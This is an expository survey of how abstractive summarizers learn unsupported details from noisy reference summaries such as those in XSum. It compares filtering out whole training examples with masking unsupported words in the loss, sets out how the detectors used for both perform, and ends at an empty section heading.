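# Training summarizers on noisy references: removing unfaithful examples or masking unsupported words

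## Noisy reference summaries and how a model learns from them

Automatic summarization is the task of turning a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the document, while abstractive systems write new ones. Modern abstractive systems are neural networks trained on pairs of texts, each made up of a source (the document) and a reference (the summary the model learns to reproduce). Training can take hundreds of thousands of pairs, and few researchers pay people to write that many summaries. Instead, they collect documents that already come with a short text that can serve as the summary.

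The people who wrote those short texts had other purposes, though. A reporter or a doctor knows more than the document contains and includes some of that extra knowledge. Such content is unsupported, meaning that the source neither states nor implies it. A model trained on enough of it learns to add similar details without having the writer's knowledge to draw on.

Two remedies work directly on the training data. Example filtering removes the whole pair of source and summary. Loss masking keeps the pair and leaves the unsupported words in the text the model reads, but gives them zero weight in the training loss. How the two compare depends partly on where the unsupported words come from and partly on how they affect the loss.

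### How researchers collect references

Much of the work on this problem uses the XSum dataset. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built it in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. A BBC article usually opens with a one-sentence introduction, labeled in the page's HTML. The researchers used that sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the source. They wanted a dataset on which copying would fail, and they succeeded. About 36 percent of the words in the references are absent from the source, against about 17 percent for comparable datasets from CNN and the Daily Mail.

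A reporter usually gives a man's full name, age and town in the opening sentence, and afterwards calls him "Mr Smith". If that sentence is removed to serve as the reference summary, the article may no longer contain those details. *PrefixNLI* (2025), a paper on catching errors while a summary is still being written, attributes the problem to the dataset's design, since the references are not really summaries and nobody required them to be faithful.

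In an invented example, the source says that a court jailed a man, named only as Smith, for robbing a shop in Leeds. The reference summary reads "John Smith, 43, has been jailed for robbing a Leeds shop". The source supports nine of these eleven words, but not "John" or "43".

In *XL-Sum*, Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) collected about a million BBC article and summary pairs in 44 languages, using the bold paragraph at the top of each article as the reference. Their raters found information that wasn't in the article in about a third of the references they checked. In more than three quarters of those, the added information was details like first names, job titles or spelled-out acronyms. For example, one reference included "President-elect Joe Biden", but the article never used the name "Joe".

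The standard contrast to XSum is CNN/DailyMail. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles to make reading tests. Both sites ran bullet points alongside their articles, and summarization researchers later joined these bullets into reference summaries. Because the summaries were added to the articles rather than cut from them, the articles stay whole, which probably explains much of why the data are cleaner than XSum's.

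How much cleaner depends on who counts, and how:

- Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators mark unsupported spans in 500 XSum references. In 76.9 percent of them, all three marked at least one word in common.
- Hasan and colleagues asked two raters per pair whether the summary held anything that a reader could not infer from the article, and counted a yes from either. The result was 71.7 percent for XSum and 24.6 percent for CNN/DailyMail.
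- Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, sorted 200 pairs from each dataset by hand. They put 55 percent of the XSum pairs in their noise categories, nearly all for a missing entity or missing evidence, and 18 percent of the CNN/DailyMail pairs.

So "about three quarters" is a fair figure for XSum under a strict reading, where a single unsupported word is enough to count a summary as unfaithful. Both studies that rated the two datasets side by side found a gap between them, but the absolute levels are less certain, as XL-Sum shows. Its creators reported the one-third figure, but human raters in *mFACE* (2022), a study of multilingual summarization, gave its references a mean score of only 0.31 for attribution, which is whether the article supports the summary. Summaries from models with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored higher than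 the references, at 0.44 to 0.47.

Hospital records are another noisy source of references. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), Adams and colleagues used the narrative section of discharge summaries as references and paired them with the notes written earlier in the stay. They found only 60 percent of the references' entities in those notes. One reference describes a patient taking cough medicine with codeine, but the matching notes record only an occasional cough.

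### Unfaithful does not mean untrue

A summary is faithful when its source supports every statement in it. By that standard, the reference is unfaithful even if every word is true. The man in Leeds may be John Smith, aged 43, and the reporter presumably checked, but someone would have to look outside the source to confirm it.

Maynez and colleagues also divide unsupported content (usually called "hallucination" in the literature) by where it comes from. An extrinsic error adds something that is not in the source, as "John" and "43" do. An intrinsic error takes material from the source and puts it together wrongly. An example would be "Smith, a Leeds shopkeeper, has been robbed", which takes Smith, Leeds, the shop and the robbery from the source but tells a false story. In one of their real examples, a model's summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article had mentioned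 him only as a candidate for the office.

Among the XSum references, 73.1 percent contained extrinsic hallucinations and 7.4 percent contained intrinsic ones. Even an intrinsic hallucination can be harmless. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" in the summary of an article that mentions Obama and the president's office without linking the two.

Maynez and colleagues argue that summaries that draw on background knowledge can be better, provided the additions are true, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. Their view seems right for human writers, but their own results count against it for models. The best model they tested, which started from the pretrained network BERT, produced unsupported content in 73.1 percent of its summaries, close to the rate in the references. Annotators agreed that the result was true in only about one in nine of those cases.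 The model had learned the journalists' habit of adding detail without the knowledge behind it.

Not every error comes from the references, however. The four models in that study made intrinsic errors in 17 to 20 percent of summaries, more than twice the rate in the references, so the models were also introducing their own distortions of the articles. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared errors across datasets and found results consistent with this. When BART, a widely used pretrained summarizer, was trained on XSum, 60 percent of errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14 percent of the generated summaries they examined contained errors, and most of those errors were intrinsic. XSum also requires much more rewording than CNN/DailyMail, so noisy references cannot explain all of the difference. Even so, cleaner references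 should mainly reduce extrinsic errors, and a model trained on perfectly clean references can still misrepresent its source.

### One word at a time

A summarizer's decoder writes the summary from left to right. At each position, it turns every word in the source and in the summary so far into a list of numbers, without access to later summary words. It combines these lists, giving more weight to the words that matter for the next choice, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

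Training adjusts the model so that the reference's words become more probable. For a reference with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one word. With natural logarithms, a word to which the model gave probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a word at 0.007 costs about 5. (Real systems work with word fragments and punctuation marks as well; whole words are enough here.)

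The words after the bar, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, come from the reference, not from the model. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Suppose the model is given the Leeds article and would start its summary with "Smith", but the reference starts with "John". The low probability the model gave "John" increases the loss. The model then receives "John" as though it had written it, which makes "Smith" easy to predict as the next word. Teacher forcing is fast because every input is known in advance, so a modern network can compute all the predictions in one pass. It also creates a mismatch, because in actual use the model has to rely on its own earlier words, including any mistakes.

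So each reference word has two roles in training, as a target the model learns to predict and as context for predicting later words.

Unsupported words most plainly teach a model to invent details when they serve as training targets. Goyal and Durrett write that training on such a word encourages the model to hallucinate. Nothing in the Leeds article favours "John" over "David" or "Michael", so the model cannot learn to get this word right, short of memorizing the example. The best it can do is lower its average loss over thousands of similar references by predicting a common first name before a surname and a plausible age after it. At generation time, it then produces a confident-looking name and age that it has no basis for.

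Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked how models learn from noisy references in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. In one XSum example, the article describes a suspect package at a Belfast political office, and the reference contains the supported word "package" and the unsupported word "Party". The model assigned "package" a high probability early in training. It learned "Party" later and gave it a lower probability throughout, as it generally did with unsupported words. As training on XSum continued, the share of generated sentences with factual errors gradually rose.

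### Both remedies as one weighted loss

Filtering and masking both fit into the loss with one more symbol, a weight wᵢ for each word:

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets every weight in a rejected example to 0, which amounts to deleting the pair. Masking sets only the weights of the unsupported words to 0. Goyal and Durrett write their masked objective this way, with Mᵢ for the weight. The Leeds example works out as follows, with made-up but plausible losses.

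| Word | Loss | Weight in ordinary training | Weight under filtering | Weight under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 5.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smith | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 43 | 6.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| been | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| jailed | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| for | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| robbing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leeds | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| shop | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
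| **Weighted total** | | **13.9** | **0** | **2.9** |

Two of the eleven words, the first name "John" and the age "43", account for 11.0 of the 13.9, or 79 percent of the loss. This somewhat overstates their effect on the model, which learns from the slope of the loss. At each position, the upward push on the correct word's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so the push can never exceed 1, however large the loss. It is nearly 1 for each of the two unsupported words and adds up to about 2.4 over the other nine. The two words therefore supply about 45 percent of the total push, which is still a large share.

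The table also shows that filtering gives up the 2.9 that masking keeps. That part covers what the model should learn from the example, which is that the jailing is the news and that Smith robbed a shop in Leeds. If the 76.9 percent rate holds for XSum's training set of 204,045 pairs, a filter that caught every reference with an unsupported word would leave only about 47,000.

Masking has a different limitation, because the weight wᵢ affects only a word's role as a prediction target. When the weight for "John" is 0, the word is no longer a target, but it remains in the decoder's input for predicting "Smith", and "John Smith, 43," remains in the input for predicting everything after that. Both remedies also need a detector, a rule or model that flags unsupported words or examples, and detectors make mistakes.

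### Who still trains on collected references

Developers of large general models mostly don't rely on datasets like these. They train first on broad text, then on instructions and on judgments of which of two answers is better, and the models learn summarization as one skill among many. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, cite several studies in which human reviewers preferred such models' summaries to the references in standard datasets. They therefore trained small models on model-written summaries instead. Model-written summaries can also be noisy. On XSum articles, an automatic check with GPT-4o flagged unfaithful spans in 70 percent of the summaries from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 25 percent of those from one with 8 billion.

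Models are still trained on text that people wrote for other purposes when general models are a poor fit or such text accumulates anyway, most clearly in medicine. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared open models fine-tuned on clinical text with proprietary GPT and Gemini models. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied a newer source of references, the AI-drafted notes that clinicians correct before signing. They estimate that in a set of 30,000 patient encounters, over 45 percent of such notes contain at least one edit that the model's input does not support. Because real edits are not public, they fine-tuned three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on simulated ones. The models covered more of what clinicians would write, but their output became less grounded in the patient's notes. One model's accuracy score fell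 from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

For languages with little training text, *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2025) found that mT5, an older and fairly small multilingual model, beat prompted general models on most metrics after it was fine-tuned on collected news summaries. In Khmer it scored 38.2 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, against 15.6 for the general model Aya-101. But ROUGE-1 favors a model trained on the same kind of references it is scored against, and the study's general models were all open ones with at most 70 billion parameters. *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026) also uses XL-Sum and describes its BBC introductions as "expert annotations".

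Some organisations want to run a small model on their own machines. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of JPMorgan Chase give cost, regulation and security as the reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning on ground-truth summaries raised the faithfulness score of their smallest model only from 0.72 to 0.73. Training it to prefer those summaries over deliberately corrupted copies raised the score to 0.77, and at 7 billion parameters both methods scored 0.96. The preference method still treats the ground-truth summary as the right answer, so an unsupported word such as "John" in it would count as correct.

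## How unsupported content is detected in training pairs

Filtering requires deciding whether the source supports each reference as a whole, while masking requires deciding this for each word. Researchers have built detectors for both, ranging from programs that only check names against the source to models that flag individual words. All of them make enough mistakes to affect training.

### Matching names and words

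A program can extract the entities (people, places, organizations, dates, numbers) from a reference and search the source for each one. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) turned this check into scores and used entity matching to filter training data. In the Leeds example, the search doesn't find "John" or "43" in the source, so the detector correctly flags both.

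Entity matching suits XSum because the details journalists add are often names and numbers. But it doesn't check any other words. If the source mentions Smith and Leeds, a reference that wrongly says a court acquitted Smith would pass, and so would one that wrongly describes him as a Leeds shopkeeper who has been robbed.

Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) tried the same lookup on every word of XSum summaries written by four models in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. The lookup scored 54 to 57 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported words that get flagged). Recall was only about 50 percent because about half of the words that human annotators had marked as unsupported appeared somewhere in the article. This may be partly because the marked phrases include small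 words like "of". A variant that used a dictionary of synonyms had an F1 of 53 to 64.

### Scoring a whole summary

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (2020) gave human labelers the same task. They had to judge whether the article covered every fact in the headline. The headline could use words that weren't in the article, as long as a reader could derive the facts from the article.

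Early detection methods compared one summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) argued for checking each summary sentence against the entire document, because a summary sentence often merges several source sentences, and a pronoun in one source sentence may refer to something in another.

Filtering by the probability requires a cutoff. *mFACE* used 0.5 on the XL-Sum references. The share that passed ranged from 28 percent in Punjabi to 69 percent in Japanese and was below half in all but three languages. The results of human checks of XL-Sum differ too widely to show whether that cutoff is too strict.

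An entailment model returns one score per summary, which is enough for filtering. Masking requires identifying the unsupported words, and scoring fragments of the summary doesn't do this because these models were trained on complete sentences. *PrefixNLI* tested them on sentence beginnings, counting a beginning as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole sentence true to the source. MiniCheck, a strong entailment model, had an F1 of 33.3 at detecting unsupported beginnings in machine-written summaries, compared with 47.6 for a model trained specifically on sentence beginnings.

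### Checking one grammatical link at a time

A dependency parser breaks a sentence into arcs, each joining a word to another word that modifies or completes it. In the Leeds reference, separate arcs join "jailed" to "Smith", "Smith" to "John", and "shop" to "Leeds". Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, proposed judging each arc separately. An arc counts as entailed if the source supports the relation it expresses between its two words.

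The detector uses a pretrained language model that takes the source and summary together as input and produces a list of numbers for each word. For each arc, which links two words in the summary, the detector joins the two words' lists with a third list representing the type of link. A small classifier then uses the combined list to estimate the probability that the source entails the arc.

Labeling dependency arcs by hand is slow and requires some knowledge of grammar, so the labels were generated automatically. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences and ranked them. Arcs that also occurred in the original sentence or in a reference paraphrase counted as entailed. New arcs in the lowest-ranked versions counted as errors, on the assumption that low-ranked paraphrases are more likely to contain made-up content. The automatic labels agreed with manual ones 82 percent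 of the time.

In their 2021 paper, Goyal and Durrett added two rules: a summary is unfaithful if it contains any bad arc, and a word is unsupported if it touches a bad arc. The second rule makes the detector usable for masking, but it can also flag words that the source supports. If the arc between "Smith" and "John" is bad, both words are flagged, although the source names Smith. This probably helps explain why the detector's precision was 69.7 percent on arcs but only 57.5 percent on words.

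### Invented errors and real ones

The same paper tested whether a detector can learn from artificial errors. Goyal and Durrett created one kind of training data with rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns in good summaries or inserted "not". They created a second kind from low-ranked paraphrases, as before. They trained three detectors on each kind: the arc model, a version of it that needs only summary-level labels, and an ordinary classifier that reads the whole summary.

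Six detectors were tested on 500 XSum summaries that annotators had already marked for Maynez and colleagues. The detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful summaries and accuracy on unfaithful ones, was between 50.9 and 54.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The detectors did well on artificial errors like those in their training data, but XSum models make different errors. On CNN/DailyMail, detectors trained on artificial data scored between 64 and 77 percent.

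Then they trained the three detectors on the other 2,000 annotated XSum summaries.

| Detector | Labels used in training | Balanced accuracy on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Arc model | Marked words | 78.7 |
| Arc model, weaker version | One label per summary | 70.9 |
| Whole-summary classifier | One label per summary | 65.6 |

Detectors trained on a small amount of human annotation scored far higher than those trained on tens of thousands of artificial examples, and annotation that marked the exact words helped most. These scores measure how well the detectors judge whole summaries, as filtering requires, so word-level annotation helps filtering as well as masking. But the detectors transfer poorly to other datasets, and the best of them scored only 55.9 percent on CNN/DailyMail.

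Zhou and colleagues produced artificial errors by deleting random words from a reference and having BART fill the gaps without access to the source, so that it had to generate plausible replacements on its own. They compared the result with the original reference, labeled the changed words as unsupported and the rest as supported, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from the source.

On XSum this detector did better than chance, but not by much. Its F1 was between 55 and 66, but 38 to 53 percent of the words in those test summaries were unsupported, so a program that flagged every word would score 55 to 69. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here, and the reported figures work out to roughly 61 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance. One cause of the weak performance was that the classifier could read only 512 word fragments at once, so it often missed the end of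 the article.

The method also treats the original reference as correct, which is a problem when references are noisy. If BART leaves "John" in place, the method labels "John" as supported, whether or not the source supports it. About three quarters of XSum references contain something unsupported, so a detector trained on them learns to accept many of the details it should catch.

### Hiding parts of the source

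Cao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Source Ablation for Faithful Summarization*, needed neither artificial errors nor human labels. Their method, MUFASSA, rests on the idea that a supported word should become harder to predict when the relevant part of the source is missing. The score for a word yᵢ is

m(yᵢ) = p(yᵢ | source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − p′(yᵢ | altered source, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability from an ordinary summarizer, and p′ comes from a summarizer trained on altered sources. A high score suggests that the word depends on the source. The alteration depends on the kind of word:

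- For names and other entities, MUFASSA masks every entity in the source.
- For verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, it shuffles the source's words, which destroys the relations between them.
- For most other words, it removes the source entirely. It does not score punctuation or very common words in this group.

In one of their examples, a summary says Scottish Labour leader Kezia Dugdale "will make decisions" about her party's future. The word "make" has a probability of 0.168 with the full article and 0.008 with the shuffled one, so it scores 0.160 and counts as supported. The probability of "Kezia" rises from 0.924 to 0.949 when the names are hidden, so it scores −0.025. The model could produce the name without the article, probably because "Scottish Labour leader" comes just before it and her name appeared in the training data.

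The score can miss support for a word that is easy to guess. If the article had given Dugdale's first name, the model might have predicted "Kezia" without using the article, and the word would still score near zero.

Cao and colleagues tested MUFASSA on summaries from strong pretrained models, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. MUFASSA scored 64.8 on XSum and 69.2 on CNN/DailyMail, while SummaC, an entailment-based metric, scored 66.3 and 66.7. Removing the source for every word gave 65.1 on XSum, so the three separate alterations did not improve the score there. The model's plain probability, with nothing subtracted, scored only 54.7.

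### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Detectors that judge whole summaries have improved since then. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to classify claims as faithful or unfaithful and explain each verdict. The model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 79.0 on XSum summaries and 84.9 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-5.2 scored 72.7 and 87.9, and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had the best XSum score, 81.5.

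Errors in the test labels may lower these scores. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found 9.1 percent of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6 percent mislabeled. *TPA* (2025) compared labels from a strong general model, Claude Opus 4.6, with human labels on 450 responses and reports 82 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

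Cost also matters when checking a training set. For 1,200 examples, Si and colleagues paid about $15 to run GPT-5.2 and 10 cents to run FaithLens. At those rates, checking XSum's 204,045 training pairs would cost about $2,600 with GPT-5.2 and $17 with FaithLens.

Finding the exact unsupported words is still much harder. Most of the recent evidence comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported spans. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark of its kind with human labels detailed enough to test detection of individual words. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, rewarding overlap with the marked spans and using a larger model to provide hints about mistakes. They compared the trained model with general models and with RL4HS, an earlier system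 also trained by reinforcement learning. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, took an approach closer to MUFASSA's. Their detector hides a summary word and checks how confidently it can recover the word from the source. They also tested LettuceDetect, which classifies each word fragment directly.

These are the results for RAGTruth's news summaries, counted by character:

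| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 64.2 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 70.1 | 46.2 | 55.7 |
| o3 | 40.7 | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| LettuceDetect | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Yamada and Arase | 42.8 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 68.4 | 36.5 |

These detectors have lower F1 scores than the 2021 arc model, which scored 65.0 on words, partly because only about 3 percent of the characters in these summaries are unsupported. When errors are that rare, even a small rate of false alarms greatly lowers precision. GPT-5 has the lowest F1 in the table, yet it wrongly flags only about 6 percent of the supported text.

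Extrinsic errors, which add information missing from the source, are the main kind in XSum's references and seem to be easier to find than contradictions. When Yamada and Arase checked a sample of their detector's decisions by hand, it had missed 12 of 71 words that added new information and 32 of 41 that contradicted the source. That sample came from RAGTruth, which contains machine-written text, and a journalist's true but unsupported details may be harder or easier to detect than a model's inventions.

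### What the errors do to the training data

The best-known masking experiment on XSum relied on the arc model, and nobody has repeated it with the newest detectors. The arc model's word-level precision was 57.5 percent and its recall 74.7 percent. If 30 of every 100 words of reference text were unsupported, the model would catch about 22 of them and miss 8. Because only 57.5 percent of its flags are correct, it would flag about 39 words in total, 17 of them wrongly.

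Masking would therefore remove 39 words from the loss. Of the 61 that remain as targets, about 8 are unsupported, or 12 percent, compared with 30 percent at the start. The masked words include 17 of the 70 supported words, or nearly a quarter.

For masking, Goyal and Durrett used a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training), with a precision of 62.0 and a recall of 83.9. At those rates, if a text had 30 unsupported words, the detector would flag about 41 words, 15 of them wrongly, and miss 5. But they picked that checkpoint because it did best on the test data, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

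If the 100 words make up five summaries of 20 words each, and the 39 flagged words are spread evenly, each summary contains seven or eight of them. A filter that removes any summary with a flagged word would then remove all five and lose all 70 supported words, whereas masking lost 17.

Each supported word has about a 24 percent chance of being flagged. If flags fell independently, a 20-word summary with no errors would go unflagged less than 1 percent of the time. In practice errors cluster, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the typical unsupported span in RAGTruth is five words long. If false alarms also came in runs of five words, about a third of these summaries would go unflagged.

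The arc model does better than either estimate. Its balanced accuracy of 78.7 percent means that it passed at least 57 percent of faithful summaries, even if it caught every unfaithful one. Many of its false alarms therefore presumably fall in summaries that also contain a real error, as when "Smith" gets flagged along with "John". These false alarms hurt masking, because each one removes a good target, but they don't affect filtering, which should remove the whole summary anyway.

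Missed words, by contrast, affect masking more than filtering. The Leeds reference has two unsupported words. If the detector has an independent 74.7 percent chance of catching each, masking leaves at least one in the loss 44 percent of the time. A filter keeps the summary only if the detector misses both, which happens about 6 percent of the time.

A filter can also score a summary by averaging the scores of its dependency arcs, which is less strict than using only the worst arc's score. Goyal and Durrett did this in 2020 because the stricter rule gave unstable results.

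Newer detectors might give considerably different numbers. If GPT-5's error rates on RAGTruth held for the same 100 words, it would catch about 21 of the 30 unsupported words and wrongly flag 4. SOPO would catch 14 and wrongly flag fewer than one. But error rates may not carry over from one dataset to another, as the arc model's sharp drop in performance on CNN/DailyMail shows.

### When one detector cleans the data and scores the result

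After training a summarizer on cleaned data, researchers need to measure whether it became more faithful. The easiest way is to check its summaries with the detector used to clean the training data, but the result can be misleading.

Suppose a detector catches invented first names but misses invented ages, and it is used both to mask the training references and to check the trained summarizer's output. The summarizer learns to stop inventing names but goes on inventing ages, because those stay in the loss. The detector then finds no errors in the new summaries, although every one of them may include a made-up age. Similarly, if the detector wrongly flags a certain kind of rewording, the summarizer learns to avoid it, and its score improves without any gain in faithfulness.

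This kind of circular evaluation is common. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) filtered datasets by entity matching, then compared the filtered and original versions using a score that also counts matching entities. The filtered versions always scored higher, which this setup nearly guarantees. Zhou and colleagues used the same detector to choose which words to skip when training translation models and to count the unsupported words in the translations. They also reported standard measures of translation quality, which don't depend on the detector.

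Goyal and Durrett scored their masked model with the same detector that had produced the masks, but they also asked seven people to judge each summary for a sample of 50 articles. Cao and colleagues evaluated their models with two metrics other than MUFASSA and with human raters. Using a different automatic metric is better than reusing the detector, but both may miss the same errors, especially if they were trained on similar data. Human judgment is the best available check for errors that both miss.

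Human labels can also be wrong. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked at four benchmarks in which people had given each summary a single label. One unsupported sentence should be enough to make a summary unfaithful, but people tended to pass a summary if most of it was right. When five language models judged the sentences separately, the human labels usually matched the average of those judgments better than the lowest one. A human reviewer then checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

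They found the same tendency within single sentences, which matters for XSum because each summary is one sentence long. Nine of the eleven words in the Leeds reference are supported, so a rater going by overall impression could easily judge it faithful. Asking about each claim separately (was his name John, was he 43, did he rob a shop) makes that mistake less likely.

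## The case for removing whole examples

Deleting a training pair removes its unsupported words entirely, while masking removes them only as targets and leaves them in the context used to predict later words. Filtering also needs only one judgment per pair, and recent detectors are much better at judging whole summaries than at finding the exact words that are unsupported. Because filtering happens before training, the training code doesn't have to change, and the filtered pairs work with any architecture. A team could even send them to a commercial fine-tuning service that gives it no control over the loss.

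Filtered data can serve other purposes too. In *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), researchers trained a model to repair errors in finished summaries, and two filtered datasets generally gave better results than the full one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports a gain from filtering in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of summaries labeled better and worse. There the researchers removed inconsistent labels. (Some methods need no detector at all, and drop the examples on which the model's own loss is highest.)

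### Removing references with unmatched names

In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues checked whether the people, places, organizations and events named in each reference matched those in the source article. They deleted any sentence with an unmatched name, and dropped the pair only if no sentences remained. Each XSum reference is a single sentence, so on XSum the rule removes whole pairs. It kept 66.4 percent of the pairs in XSum, 92.8 percent in Newsroom, another news dataset, and 99.9 percent in CNN/DailyMail, where it mostly shortened the summaries, removing about 3 percent of their sentences.

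The rule is lenient. It counts a whole name as matched if any part of the name appears in the source, so "Obama" in the article supports "Barack Obama" in the summary. It also ignores dates and numbers, because writers express them in too many ways. It would therefore keep the Leeds pair, since "Smith" matches "John Smith" and it doesn't check "43".

Nan and colleagues fine-tuned BART five times on each version of the data. On XSum, the share of names in the output that matched the source rose from 93.6 to 98.2 percent, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. The other two datasets had less to fix, so the share of matched names rose by a point or less, and ROUGE-1 fell by at most 0.3.

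These results are good, but the test was easy because the researchers also filtered the test articles. They had a sound reason, since an invented name that also appeared in the reference could otherwise have counted as correct. But the filtering removed the articles on which a summarizer is most likely to invent something. The same matching rule was used to clean the data and score the output, and nobody rated the summaries by hand.

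Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, tested both kinds of article and used human raters. Their model first writes an entity chain, which is a list of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, and then writes the summary. To train it, they put each reference's own entities in front of the reference. Their filter keeps a pair only if the source contains everything in the chain. It also checks dates and numbers, so it would remove the Leeds pair. It kept 62,700 of XSum's 204,000 training pairs, or 31 percent.

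The chain also allows a correction while the model is writing. A program deletes from the model's chain whatever the source doesn't contain, and the model writes its summary from the shortened chain. Narayan and colleagues call this the drop-prompt mechanism.

They divided the test set into 3,500 "matched" articles, where the source contains every entity in the reference, and 7,800 "unmatched" ones, where at least one is missing. Three people rated the faithfulness of each summary from 1 to 5 for 50 articles of each kind. PEGASUS in the table is a pretrained summarizer without the entity chain.

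| Model | Training pairs | Faithfulness, matched | Faithfulness, unmatched | ROUGE-1, matched | ROUGE-1, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | All | 4.20 | 3.15 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| PEGASUS | Filtered | 4.39 | 3.37 | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| Entity chain | All | 4.13 | 3.31 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Entity chain | Filtered | 4.19 | 3.55 | 44.9 | 44.3 |
| Entity chain with drop-prompt | All | 4.09 | 3.53 | 45.0 | 44.9 |
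| Entity chain with drop-prompt | Filtered | 4.41 | 3.85 | 44.6 | 42.9 |

Filtering raised a model's faithfulness rating in every comparison, by up to about a third of a point, but with only 50 articles of each kind, none of these differences was statistically significant. On the unmatched articles, a model with both filtering and drop-prompt was rated significantly more faithful than the same model with neither.

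Filtering lowered ROUGE slightly on matched articles and by two to five points on unmatched ones. Some of that loss is desirable, because the references for unmatched articles contain names that the source lacks, and a model that generates unsupported names will sometimes match one by chance, which raises its score. The raters also gave the filtered models higher scores for overall quality on the unmatched articles, with PEGASUS rising from 2.93 to 3.09.

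Filtering did not stop the guessing, however. On unmatched articles, only half of the entities that the filtered PEGASUS wrote were in the source, up from 36 percent. One article reports that the football club Walsall has signed a defender and gives only his surname, Leahy. Three models trained on filtered data each added a different first name (Declan, Paddy and Conor), while the reference has Luke. Only drop-prompt gave the surname alone.

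A likely reason is that filtering removes bad examples without adding good ones. BBC opening sentences usually give full names. In the pairs that remain after filtering, the article gives the full name too, so the model still learns to write full names and gets few examples of how to summarize an article that gives only a surname.

Some invented names also come from faithful references. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* describes a summary of a story about evacuating Americans that mentions Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who isn't in the article. The researchers think the model remembered him from other training articles. If those articles named him, no filter would have removed them. In *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* (2024), researchers replaced entities in the source and checked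 whether the summary used the new entities or the original ones. Models trained on filtered data did relatively well among the existing methods, but still often produced the original entity.

### Filtering with an entailment model

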